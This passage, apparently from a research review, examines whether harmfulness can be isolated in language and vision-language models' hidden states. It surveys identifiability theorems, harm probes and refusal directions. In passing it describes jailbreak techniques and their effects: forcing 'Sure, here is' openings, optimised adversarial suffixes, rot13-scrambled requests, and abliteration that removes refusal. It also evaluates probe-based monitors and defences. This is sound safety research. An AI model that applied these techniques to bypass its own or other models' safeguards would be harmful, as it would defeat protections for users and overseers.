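Other theorems rely on different forms of supervision. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz et al., 2024) defines a concept as a flat subspace of the representation space, such as a plane, and proves that one can recover chosen concepts up to a linear transformation without recovering every other factor. The proof uses datasets that each satisfy a condition on a concept. For harmfulness, one such dataset would be a collection of harmful prompts, which somebody would again have to label.

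*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies similar theory to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Its theorem shows that the factors relevant to the reward can be recovered up to an invertible transformation. The learned representation must be sufficient for its target, which is the reward, so the reward provides the supervision. The representation must also be statistically independent of the environment that the data came from. Harmfulness would violate this second condition whenever harm rates differ between sources. If 10% of text prompts and 50% of image prompts are harmful, then knowing that a prompt is harmful makes it more likely to be an image prompt. Any invertible function of harmfulness carries the same information about the source, so no representation can both recover harmfulness and be independent of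 the source.

### Yes-or-no labels, ambiguous inputs and one-sided topics

The theorems about pairs assume continuous factors, while most harm labels are yes or no. Even with ideal pairs, an encoder that depends only on such a label has just two possible outputs, so its differential entropy is minus infinity. The correct encoder therefore has an infinite loss, and an encoder that also uses other factors has a lower one. A graded harm score or an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels would avoid this problem.

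Discrete factors do not always cause trouble in practice. Cai and colleagues trained encoders on real photographs of objects that varied in seven independent, discrete ways, with captions generated from templates. The encoders generally kept the factors that the captions stated correctly, but classifiers could barely predict, from the encoders' outputs, the factors that the captions omitted or usually replaced at random. However, the captions stated several factors at once, which gave the encoders more distinct outputs to spread out than a single yes-or-no label would.

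Invertible mixing is a harder condition to meet. The igniter request violates it because the photograph and words do not determine whether the request is harmful. One could instead define harmfulness as a fixed function of content, $s = \ell(c)$, so that the input does determine it. But then $s$ cannot vary once $c$ is fixed, which violates the assumption that every combination of factors can occur. Both conditions can hold only if harmfulness varies within a topic and can be determined from the input. A stated purpose can meet both requirements, so the theory suits expressed intent better than harm in general.

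The variation also has to occur within every topic:

$$0 < P(s = 1 \mid c) < 1 \quad \text{for every topic } c .$$

Suppose half of a dataset's prompts are about weapons and half about cooking, and 95% of the weapons prompts and 5% of the cooking prompts are harmful. A probe that detects only the topic would classify harmfulness correctly 95% of the time. If the rates were 100% and 0%, no method could separate topic from harmfulness in that data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about sentiment and topic. For some topics, the harmless examples needed to separate the two may never be available, because nearly every request is harmful.

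### A theorem about latent intent

An attacker can often get a chat model to comply with a harmful request by forcing its answer to begin with "Sure, here is". Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Shallow to Deep* that the user's malicious intent fades from the hidden states as the model produces this opening. To counter this, they train a probe meant to detect the intent whatever the opening, and justify it with an identifiability theorem.

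They write the hidden state as $h = f(q, r)$. Here $q$ is the "latent intent", for example to learn how to make bombs, and $r$ is the "style", which includes the prompt template and any answer text so far. The training data contains several views of each query. A harmful query appears alone, with a compliant opening, with an adversarial suffix, and with the first part of a harmful answer. The probe $g$ minimises

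$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(h) - g(h^+)\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{un}}(g(h)) ,$$

where $h$ and $h^+$ come from two views of the same query. The second term penalises a probe for giving different queries similar vectors. In practice it is minus the average logarithm of the distance from each query's vector to its nearest neighbour in the batch.

The theorem has two stated conditions. Intent and style must be independent, and a chain of paired views must connect every style to every other. According to the theorem, the best probe under these conditions recovers $q$ up to an invertible transformation. The first term forces all views of a query to have the same vector, so the probe ignores style. The second is supposed to force different intents to have different vectors.

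For continuous intents, this last step has the same gap as the earlier theorems, since a uniform output does not guarantee that the function is invertible. For a finite list of training queries, the step is sound because two queries with the same vector in one batch would make the loss infinite. The theorem also requires that the hidden state still determine the intent in every view, which Zhou and colleagues do not state. If a compliant opening erased the intent, no probe could recover it from those views. The proposed remedy can therefore work only if their diagnosis is wrong, or at least overstated.

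The more important problem is that $q$ need not isolate harmfulness. All views of a query share its topic, wording and language as well as its harmfulness, so the loss does not make the probe discard any of them. The second term also pushes every query away from every other, so it separates a question about bombs from one about poison just as it separates either from a bread recipe. The loss uses no harm labels. The theorem therefore concerns recovery of the query as a whole. Harmfulness may be a function of $q$, but learning that function would still require labels.

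The data does not meet the independence condition either. Zhou and colleagues describe a balanced design in which harmful and safe queries both appear with a compliant opening, but they list only two views for safe queries in the training data, the query alone and the query with part of a helpful answer. As described, the fixed opening "Sure, here is" and the adversarial suffixes occur only with harmful queries, so the training does not determine how the probe responds to a safe query with that opening.

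Zhou and colleagues then use the probe to fine-tune the model. For a harmful query, they penalise each generated token if the probe maps its hidden state to a vector similar to the query's. They expect a refusal to break the similarity and so escape the penalty. But their definition of style includes openings such as "I cannot", so a probe that ignored style completely would give refusals and harmful answers the same score. The penalty can favour refusals only if the probe is less invariant to style than in the theorem. This may well be the case, because no training view contains a refusal.

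The fine-tuning reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 27.1% to zero for attacks that supply the opening of the response and from 47.8% to 18.6% for an attack with optimised suffixes. The ablations vary the training views and the strength of each term, but none replaces the probe with an ordinary harm classifier, so these results do not show that the probe isolates harm.

### Lost information or a misplaced probe

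The evidence that intent fades comes from a small experiment. Zhou and colleagues took 100 blunt harmful queries from AdvBench and 100 safe ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They trained a linear probe to tell them apart from Llama-2-7B-Chat's final-layer hidden states at the end of each query, where it was more than 98% accurate. They then forced the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here is" and applied the same probe at later positions. Its accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, and stayed there or slightly higher as the answer continued.

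Accuracy can fall like this even if the information is still present. Suppose the probe reads a single number, $+1$ for harmful queries and $-1$ for safe ones, with a threshold of 0. If the compliant opening lowers every number by 3, harmful queries score $-2$ and safe ones $-4$. The old probe now calls them all safe and is right half the time, but a new probe with a threshold of $-3$ would still classify every query correctly. Testing whether the information was lost requires training a new probe at each position.

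The choice of layer makes such a shift likely, because the final hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token. At the end of a query, an aligned model is about to refuse a harmful request or answer a safe one, so the probe may have detected the upcoming refusal. After "Sure, here is", the next word is likely to be similar for both kinds of query.

Zhou and colleagues also plotted the hidden states along two principal components, and the harmful and safe groups merged after the opening. This counts somewhat against a simple shift, which would have kept the groups apart. But the plot shows only the two directions of greatest variance, and the groups may still differ along others.

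A larger experiment comes closer to the right test. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) trained probes on hidden states taken every 25 tokens from the answers in 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful. They compared probes on the last generated token with probes on a copy of the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, which they inserted partway through the answer. Probes on the inserted marker were more than 99.5% accurate across several model families, while those on the last generated token were consistently and substantially worse.

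The marker is the same in every conversation, so its hidden state can differ between harmful and benign ones only because of the earlier text. Information about harmfulness was therefore still available to the model. Inserting the marker also changed how some models responded. With it, most well-aligned models refused more than 95% of the time, even after a long harmful opening had been written for them.

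This does not prove that the representation of the original intent remained intact. The inserted marker can draw on the harmful answer as well as the query, and harmful and benign conversations became easier to separate as the answers grew longer, so the model may have detected the harm anew from its own answer. Both experiments are consistent with harm becoming harder to detect at the latest generated token while remaining detectable elsewhere.

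### Pairs that differ in several concepts

Ordinary pairs of texts usually differ in several concepts at once. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) shows that such pairs can sometimes be enough to identify the concepts, even without labels for which ones changed. In one of its examples, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame". The description, colour and texture change, while the shape and object stay the same.

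The theorems assume that the hidden state is a linear function of the concepts, $h = Ac$, where $c$ now lists all the concepts. The difference between two hidden states is then $A\delta$, where $\delta$ records how much each concept changed. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) encodes this difference as a short list of numbers and reconstructs it from them, while limiting how many of the numbers are nonzero on average.

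Without that limit, they can prove recovery only up to an invertible linear map $L$. The decoder then learns $AL$ in place of $A$, and the $k$-th learned steering vector is

$$A L e_k = \sum_j L_{jk}\, a_j ,$$

where $e_k$ selects the $k$-th column and $a_j$ is the true direction for concept $j$. Each learned vector can thus change every concept. If the two concepts were harmfulness and topic, one learned vector might raise both, while the other raised harmfulness and lowered topic. A linear probe could still read harmfulness from a combination of the two, but neither vector would steer it alone. Undoing the mixture requires pairs that differ in a single known concept, which is the supervision that the method is meant to avoid.

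Sparsity can rule out the mixture. When only harmfulness changes, the correct coordinates contain one nonzero number and the mixed coordinates contain two. Joshi and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, any mixture increases the average number of nonzero coordinates. The proof requires that, for each concept, every other concept changes in at least one pair where this one stays the same. With harmfulness, topic and tone, pairs that change each possible combination of two are enough, so no pair has to change only one concept. If harmfulness and topic always change together, the method cannot separate them.

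The size of each change must also vary continuously, which is again a problem for yes-or-no harm labels. Suppose that harmfulness and topic each switch between two values, and that both switch in 60% of pairs, only harmfulness in 20%, and only topic in 20%. The correct coordinates then have $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 2 = 1.6$ nonzero entries on average. If the coordinates are instead half the sum and half the difference of the two changes, one is exactly zero when both concepts switch, and neither is zero when only one switches. The average is then $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$. The wrong coordinates are sparser than the correct ones, so the method does not rule them out.

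The researchers tested SSAEs on the final-layer hidden states of Gemma-2-2B and a small Pythia model. They scored each method by how closely its learned dimensions correlated with labelled concepts, where 1 is perfect. These are some of the results for Gemma:

| Dataset | SSAE | Gemma Scope SAE | Linear probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts, one changing per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
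| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The SSAE had a large advantage on simple data built to satisfy its assumptions, but on refusal, the behaviour closest to harmfulness, it did no better than an ordinary SAE and much worse than a probe trained with labels. Giving the SSAE more dimensions than there were changing concepts substantially lowered its identification score but made its steering vectors more accurate, which weakens the link between identification and control.

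### Theorems for two safety dictionaries

In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply identifiability theory to vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot actions. They use a VLM to list objects and other concepts from robot tasks, such as "bowl" and "gasoline", and a language model to write sentences containing each concept. For each concept, they run its sentences through the robot model and take the first principal component of the hidden states as the concept's direction. At run time, they express a hidden state as a sparse combination of these directions, with coefficients $z_i$, and compute a risk score $\sum_i w_i |z_i|$. If the score exceeds a threshold, they weaken the riskiest concepts.

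By their theorem, each estimated direction approaches the true one as the number of sentences grows, if the sentences for a concept activate mainly that concept, the concept's signal stands out from the noise, and the noise is bounded. To recover the whole dictionary, they also assume that the directions for different concepts are sufficiently distinct.

The example sentences fit these assumptions poorly. Every gasoline sentence mentions gasoline, while the actions, places and other objects vary. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which removes much of what the sentences share, including the concept. The theorem's formula skips this step, but its leading direction then also contains whatever all robot instructions have in common, so the directions for different concepts become alike. The method may work better than this argument implies, since Wen and colleagues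 report that suppressing one concept mainly affected tasks involving the corresponding hazard.

Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would identify concepts such as "gasoline" and "knife", but not harmfulness. Harmfulness comes from the weights $w_i$, which a language model assigns to each concept. Adding up separate risks also misses hazards that depend on a combination. A metal pan is safe on a stove and dangerous in a microwave, and the reverse is true of a plastic bowl. If each concept contributes a fixed amount, the scores of the two dangerous combinations add up to the same total as those of the two safe ones, so no choice of weights can put both dangerous combinations above a threshold and both safe ones below it.

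The defence nevertheless reduced the rate at which OpenVLA, an open robot model, carried out hazardous instructions from 84.7% to 7.8%. Wen and colleagues built the benchmark by adding hazards to ordinary tasks, often naming them outright, as in "gasoline-filled jerry can" or "poisoned white mug". Detecting the hazardous concept is often enough for such instructions. In a separate test on the same benchmark with the VLM Qwen2.5-VL, the rate was 73.4% without any defence, 27.6% with a dictionary built from another benchmark, and 10.9% with a dictionary built for this one. Some of the concepts evidently carry over between benchmarks, but the protection depends on which ones are in the dictionary.

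Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, study text-only models and try to recover a whole safety subspace. They assume that $k$ features differ between safe and unsafe responses, and that the directions of these features span a $k$-dimensional subspace. Their first theorem states that the difference in means between the two classes recovers this subspace with an error of exactly $\sqrt{k-1}$, regardless of the amount of data. Their second theorem states that an SAE can make the error arbitrarily small.

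The first result follows from the error measure, which is the distance between the projections onto the estimated and true subspaces. A difference in means is a single vector, so even if it lies inside the true $k$-dimensional subspace, its squared error is $1 + k - 2 = k - 1$. Any other single vector in the subspace has the same error, even one that separates the classes perfectly. Several difference vectors, for example one for each type of harm, could span more of the subspace and reduce the error without an SAE. The theorem therefore compares one direction with many, and does not show that SAE features are better than hidden states for finding the subspace.

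The second result assumes most of what we want to prove. Every feature unrelated to safety must have exactly the same average in both classes, so the classes cannot differ in topic, length or phrasing. Wang and colleagues compare safe responses, such as refusals, with harmful completions, which probably differ in all three. The SAE must also already have a dedicated feature for each concept, with little overlap between them. Given such an SAE, we can find the safety features by choosing those whose averages differ between the classes.

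When Wang and colleagues started fine-tuning from the selected features, 96.8% of Gemma-2-2B's responses were safe, compared with 87.6% for the same kind of fine-tuning from a random start. Amplifying the features also reduced the toxicity of responses to harmful prompts by up to 32%, so the features do influence the model's behaviour. The features' automatically generated descriptions include "Governance and ethics in research", "Data privacy and user consent" and "Legal considerations and regulations", subjects that can come up as easily in harmless requests as in harmful ones.

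## Reading harmfulness from hidden states with probes

Isolating harmfulness requires labels, so most researchers train a probe on labeled data. The large studies use only text prompts, although some of the models they test can also read images. Their results still matter for VLMs because developers often build a VLM by further training a language model on images and text. But they don't establish whether a probe trained on text also works on images.

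Most of these studies report an AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Harmful intent in base, chat and refusal-free models

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested 12 small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, three from each of the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. The three were a base model (trained only to predict text), a chat model, and an "abliterated" version of the chat model. Abliteration finds the direction that drives refusal and removes it from the weights.

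The study fitted one direction per model, using 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 ordinary ones from Alpaca. For each prompt, it took the largest value of each hidden-state coordinate across the tokens, at a layer chosen using separate validation prompts. The test set also included harmful prompts from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and the safe prompts from XSTest, which sound alarming, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

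The average AUROC was 0.982. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the probes caught 79.7% of harmful ones. A difference in means had nearly the same AUROC (0.975) but caught only 70.6%, so small differences near the top of the AUROC scale can matter a lot in practice. Scores for the abliterated models were within 0.003 of those for the chat models.

An earlier study, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), fitted its detector without harmful examples. It found the direction in which the last-token hidden states of 200 Alpaca prompts varied most, then flagged any prompt whose hidden state made an unusual angle with that direction. The AUROC was 0.937 to 0.964 for separating AdvBench from Alpaca and 1.000 for separating AdvBench from XSTest. These results cover two small Qwen models and their variants. In each case, the study used the layer that scored best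 on the test prompts themselves (layer 20 of 24 in five of the six cases).

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) used the WildGuardMix dataset to fit a harm direction at every layer of four chat models from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then measured how far each prompt's hidden state pointed along that direction. For harmful prompts, this value rose steadily through the middle layers, while for harmless ones it stayed flat or fluctuated. A small classifier trained on the shape of this curve had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 84.7 to 89.3 out of 100 on eight benchmarks. Its scores were above 95 on SimpleSafetyTests but between 63 and 75 on ToxicChat.

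*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) probed only the final layer of a single model, Llama-3.1-8B. F1 was 99% on WildJailbreak but 83% and 84% on two other benchmarks. These scores do not establish the paper's conclusion that information about harmfulness is linearly separable, because its probes have 12.6 million parameters, whereas a linear probe on this model needs about four thousand.

Harmful and harmless prompts are thus easy to tell apart even in base models, before any safety training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes trained on four base models also worked on later models built from them. The direction between the class means had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. Such transfer can fail, however, as Llorente-Saguer's study of 12 models shows. The direction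 turned by 73 degrees between Gemma-3's base and chat versions. At a 1% false positive rate, the base model's direction caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the chat model, while the chat model's own direction caught 75.1%. Neither study tested whether probes also transfer from a language model to a VLM built from it.

The results for abliterated models make it unlikely that the probes only detect that a model is about to refuse. The probes could still be detecting a prompt's topic and wording rather than its harmfulness, because removing refusal would also leave that information in place.

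### How a topic becomes part of the direction

Suppose that a hidden state depends on harmfulness $H$ and on one topic $T$, say weapons. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

$$h = aH + bT + \varepsilon .$$

The vectors $a$ and $b$ are the true directions for harm and for the topic, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with the same average in both classes. Subtracting the mean of the harmless prompts from the mean of the harmful ones gives

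$$v = a + b\,\big(E[T \mid H=1] - E[T \mid H=0]\big) .$$

If 90% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones are about weapons, then $v = a + 0.8\,b$, so the direction $v$ that we wanted to call "harm" also contains most of the weapons direction $b$.

How much this matters depends on the size of $b$. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 2. Leaving out the noise, a prompt's score is $v^\top h = H + 3.2\,T$:

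| | About weapons | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Harmless | 3.2 | 0.0 |

The AUROC on this dataset is 0.99, because the probe misranks only the 1% of comparisons that pair a harmful prompt on another topic with a harmless one about weapons. But a threshold that catches 95% of the harmful prompts must be below 1, so it also flags every harmless question about weapons. Even if the hidden states contained no information about harm ($a = 0$), the AUROC would still be 0.90.

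If every harmful prompt is instead paired with a harmless one on the same topic, weapons appear in 90% of both classes, the term in brackets is $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$, and $v = a$. The same formula applies to any other feature that differs between the classes, and matching by topic does not remove differences in tone or length. Even when $v = a$, the score is $a^\top h = H\,\|a\|^2 + T\,a^\top b$, which still shifts with the topic unless $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular. A trained linear probe can correct for this if the topic varies within each class in its training data. In the unmatched data, the 10% of exceptions allow it to make part of the same correction.

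Datasets of harmful and ordinary prompts can differ in ways that are easy to overlook. According to Llorente-Saguer's study of 12 models, every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does, so a classifier that checks only the final punctuation has an AUROC above 0.99. That study removed the punctuation before its analysis. The methods section of the earlier study on two Qwen models describes no such step, although its detector uses the last token, where a full stop would have the most influence. Shared final punctuation might explain why the angles of its harmful prompts varied by only about 0.03 radians, compared with 0.27 for ordinary ones.

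Repeating the fit on new samples from the same dataset does not reveal this problem. Mohammad and Bayazıt's directions hardly changed between random splits (cosine similarity above 0.97), but a direction that mixed harm with topic would be just as stable. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about refusal directions, which researchers usually compute from two separately collected datasets. To address this, it writes both classes from shared templates, so that paired prompts differ only in the phrase that should trigger abstention.

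### Harmless prompts in a harmful form

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested what probes learn from the usual datasets. They trained probes on the last token's final-layer hidden state in seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. On held-out prompts from the training datasets, accuracy was at least 98.8%. Probes trained on Alpaca and one harmful dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, did much worse on harmful prompts from other datasets. They recognised at most 30.5% of HarmBench and 43.4% of AdvBench, and in some cases almost none.

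These figures are so low that the probes must have been systematically wrong, probably because the harmful training prompts were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions. AdvBench also consists of instructions, so a probe that had learned to detect questions would classify its prompts as harmless. This would also help explain why Llorente-Saguer's probes reached an AUROC of 0.961 for HarmBench against Alpaca, since their harmful training examples were AdvBench's instructions. The two results also use different measures, and a shift in all the scores can greatly reduce accuracy without affecting AUROC.

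For a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous terms in four harmful datasets with harmless ones, similar in sound or form where possible, while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes to distinguish the original harmful prompts from ordinary instructions, taken from either Alpaca or Dolly, and then tested them on the cleaned prompts, for which the correct answer is "harmless". Accuracy fell from 98.6–100% on the original prompts to 8–37% on the cleaned ones. The probes were flagging most requests that had the form of a harmful prompt, whether or not the content was harmful.

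GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts and kept their harmless meaning. On AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy recovered to between 82.7% and 100%. The rewording didn't change the topic, so the earlier errors must have come from phrasing and sentence structure. Individual words also mattered, as the probes flagged 40–80% of the safe XSTest prompts. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84–100% accurate on the original datasets and usually above 95%.

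The cleaned prompts are a harsh test, because some are in odd English and the probes' training data had no harmless examples of that form. The failure applies only to those probes and their training data, and a better probe might still find harm in the same hidden states. Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. That check used only the original datasets, where the wording is often enough to tell whether a prompt is safe, so it does not show how the models would have judged the cleaned prompts.

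*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests whether probes work better when the model is instructed to classify the prompt before its hidden state is read. The instruction made probes transfer better to new datasets in Llama and Gemma models, by about 3 points of AUROC in Gemma, but had no clear advantage over a neutral instruction in Qwen. The paper presents the gain as a more transferable readout and does not claim to have found harmfulness itself.

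### Probing a model that has learned nothing

If a probe detects something the model learned about harm, it should fail on an untrained model. Maruyama and Pace tested this with OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. They used 39 of these, starting at initialisation, when the weights are random. At each checkpoint, they computed difference-in-means directions at layer 15 between Alpaca prompts and seven categories of harmful prompts from BeaverTails, such as violence and privacy violation.

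The AUROC was about 0.9 from the start. A random network's hidden states depend on which tokens the prompt contains, even though the network has no concept of violence, because each hidden state is a running total that begins with the token's own vector. If the two classes use different words, their average hidden states also differ. Crime vocabulary would cause such a difference, as would question marks if one dataset consists of questions and the other of instructions.

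Maruyama and Pace then had a language model reword the test prompts to avoid the training vocabulary. For some categories, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it remained near the maximum even at initialisation, so the reworded prompts still contained some giveaway.

The cleaned prompts from Wang and colleagues worked better as a test. The AUROC for separating harmful prompts from their cleaned versions was near chance at initialisation and tended to rise during training. When the reworded versions served as the harmless prompts instead, high scores reappeared early in training because the harmful and harmless prompts now differed in sentence structure. The rise on the cleaned prompts is modest evidence that the model learns something relevant to harm, though these results cover only one model. The random network is also a useful baseline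 for other studies, since any score it reaches on a test set requires no knowledge of harm.

### Requests matched by wording or topic

XSTest pairs each type of safe prompt with unsafe prompts, such as "How can I kill a person?", that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos trained probes on seven of eight groups of prompt types and tested them on the remaining one. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931 across the four base models, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. The hidden states therefore contained information that these simple text features missed.

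The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, a benchmark by different authors that includes "hard" prompts, which sound harmful but are benign. The probes' AUROC was 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the classifier. At their default threshold, they flagged 29–42% of the hard benign prompts but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so they were evidently responding in part to how harmful a prompt sounds.

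Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, paired harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic. Language models wrote the pairs, such as a request to deploy malware and a request to analyse it during an authorised investigation. Schwarz reviewed and labelled all 450 pairs by hand and used a separately generated set of 70 for the main test. The probes adapted Llorente-Saguer's difference-in-means method, fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca, to five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

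The probes separated AdvBench from XSTest prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.996, but on the 70 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, their AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. Schwarz had set the thresholds to catch 95% of AdvBench prompts. On the matched pairs, these thresholds caught at least 94.3% of the harmful requests but also blocked 68.6% to 98.6% of the harmless ones, with the highest rate (69 of 70) for Llama 3.1 8B.

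Within a pair, however, the harmful request scored higher 83–93% of the time. The formula for $v$ explains this pattern. The two requests in a pair share a topic, so the topic's contribution cancels when we compare their scores, and even a small harm component can rank them correctly. The topic's contribution doesn't cancel when we apply a single threshold to all requests, so a harmless request on a risky topic can score higher than a harmful one on a milder topic.

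Schwarz's text-only classifiers had an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.987 on AdvBench against XSTest, so telling those two datasets apart takes no understanding of harm. The same doubt applies to the XSTest scores in both of Llorente-Saguer's studies. In the study of 12 models, the XSTest prompts, which are meant to be difficult, were easier to separate from harmful ones than ordinary Alpaca prompts were. On the matched pairs, the text classifiers scored close to chance, at 0.535 and 0.567. The probes did clearly better, so they had learned something about harm that carried over to new requests.

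Better training data recovers much of the loss. When Schwarz trained probes for three of the models on some of the matched pairs, the AUROC on the remaining pairs was 0.980 to 0.995, and it stayed above 0.93 on two other collections of pairs. But text classifiers trained the same way reached about 0.955, so most of the distinction could be learned from the wording alone.

Schwarz got a more encouraging result with a probe built from 4,082 requests in 43 categories, none of them from the matched pairs. The probe was a difference in means, corrected for variation within each class. Its AUROC on the 70 pairs was 0.945 to 0.974, and the harmful request scored higher in every pair. With thresholds set on the same 4,082 requests, this probe and a related one caught 87.1–97.1% of harmful requests and blocked 12.9–25.7% of harmless ones. The data, the formula and the prompt format all changed at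 once, so we can't tell which of them helped. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from wording without a text classifier trained on the same requests.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found a similar pattern for harmful requests to AI agents that can use tools. A probe on hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.97–0.99, and a text classifier reached 0.97–0.98. When the probe was trained without harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, it flagged 91–100% of those harmless requests as harmful. With such requests added to the training data, both the probe and the text classifier caught at least 98.4% of harmful requests at a 5% false-positive rate. A language model wrote the harmless requests from controlled templates, which may have made them easy to recognise.

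*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) has the largest matched dataset, with about a million prompts. Wu and Wei took requests from 31 public datasets and had Claude rewrite each one and write a harmless twin that kept as many of its words as possible. In one pair, the harmful request is for a printer that makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the twin has "stage money" instead. The two prompts in a pair typically differ by seven words. When a word kept appearing only in harmful prompts or only in harmless ones, Wu and Wei used it in the opposite kind in later pairs, so that no single word would reveal the label.

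They also placed these pairs inside jailbreak templates. In a fifth of the resulting prompts, a code such as rot13 scrambles the request, so the deciding words do not appear in plain text. They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, for these tasks and others such as judging whether a statement is true. Probe error was lower for larger models on every task and in every family. On the truth task, the AUROC of a probe that reads all layers rose from 0.82 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.944 for the largest. This is consistent with larger models representing these distinctions more clearly, but larger models also have longer hidden states, which give a probe more input features.

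### What high scores can establish

The studies differ greatly in how well they control for topic and wording. In this table, "new sources" means harmful prompts from datasets not used to train the probe.

| Study | Matched prompts | New sources of harmful prompts | Hard benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llorente-Saguer, 12 models | No | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | XSTest |
| Llorente-Saguer, two Qwen families | No | AdvBench (no harmful training data) | XSTest |
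| Mohammad and Bayazıt | No | Seven benchmarks | XSTest |
| Tsatsos | By alarming words | OR-Bench | XSTest, OR-Bench |
| Schwarz | By topic | 450 new pairs | Matched requests, XSTest |
| Wu and Wei | By most of the wording | No | Harmless twins |
| Wang and colleagues | Cleaned versions | AdvBench, HarmBench | XSTest |
| Maruyama and Pace | Cleaned versions | AdvBench, HarmBench and others | No |

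Prompts from a new source may not cover new types of harm. HarmBench and AdvBench, for instance, both contain requests about weapons and cybercrime. Wu and Wei kept their test pairs separate from the training pairs but did not hold out whole categories. Maruyama and Pace came closer to testing unfamiliar harms. They fitted a direction to one category, such as privacy violation, and tested it on general collections of harmful prompts, though the categories may still overlap.

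A probe's high scores on new prompts show that the harm label can be read from hidden states, at least for prompts like those in the test. This is enough for a monitor whose users send similar prompts, but it is weak evidence about the model itself, because classifiers based on word counts or a random network can score nearly as well on the same data.

Disentanglement also requires that the probe's score track harmfulness without varying with topic or phrasing, on a test that a text-only classifier and an untrained copy of the model both fail. Schwarz's and Tsatsos's probes meet part of this standard. On matched requests, they beat text classifiers trained on the same data, but their scores also rise when a harmless request concerns a dangerous subject.

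In a further test that bears on the definition of harm, Wu and Wei paired the same content once with a policy clause it violates and once with a clause it does not. A probe that detected only harm in the content could not tell the two versions apart, because the content is identical. To succeed, a probe has to respond to the relation between the content and the policy, which a fixed direction for harmful content would not capture.

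## Telling harmfulness apart from refusal by steering

A probe can detect information that a model never uses. Steering tests whether the model uses it. If adding a direction to the hidden states changes the model's behaviour, the later layers must respond to that direction. Safety researchers usually measure refusal, but a model can refuse for reasons unrelated to harm.

### The refusal direction

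In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in a range of open chat models. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them stop refusing harmful ones. The direction is the difference between the models' mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. *COSMIC* (2025) explains that it is taken from the tokens after the user's instruction, where the model prepares the first word of its answer. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that Arditi and colleagues chose the direction for its effect on refusal, not for how well it separated the two kinds of prompt.

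A direction chosen this way may not represent harm. The hidden states at those tokens may also reflect whether the model is about to refuse, and this signal enters the difference in means just as a topic does. Let $a$ be the true direction for harm and $r$ the direction for being about to refuse. If the model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, the difference in means is $v = a + 0.9\,r$. Adding $v$ triggers refusal, but $r$ alone may cause this, so the experiment could give the same result even if the hidden states at this position did not represent harm at all ($a = 0$).

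Steering along a true harm direction should also trigger refusal, because developers train models to refuse requests they recognise as harmful. Refusal alone therefore does not show whether a direction represents harmfulness or refusal itself.

Separating harmfulness from refusal helps explain why a model wrongly answers a harmful request. The model may need more or better safety training data if it failed to represent the harm, but if it represented the harm and still answered, the fault lies in the link between that representation and refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* notes that refusal rates cannot distinguish these cases.

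### Two token positions and an inverted question

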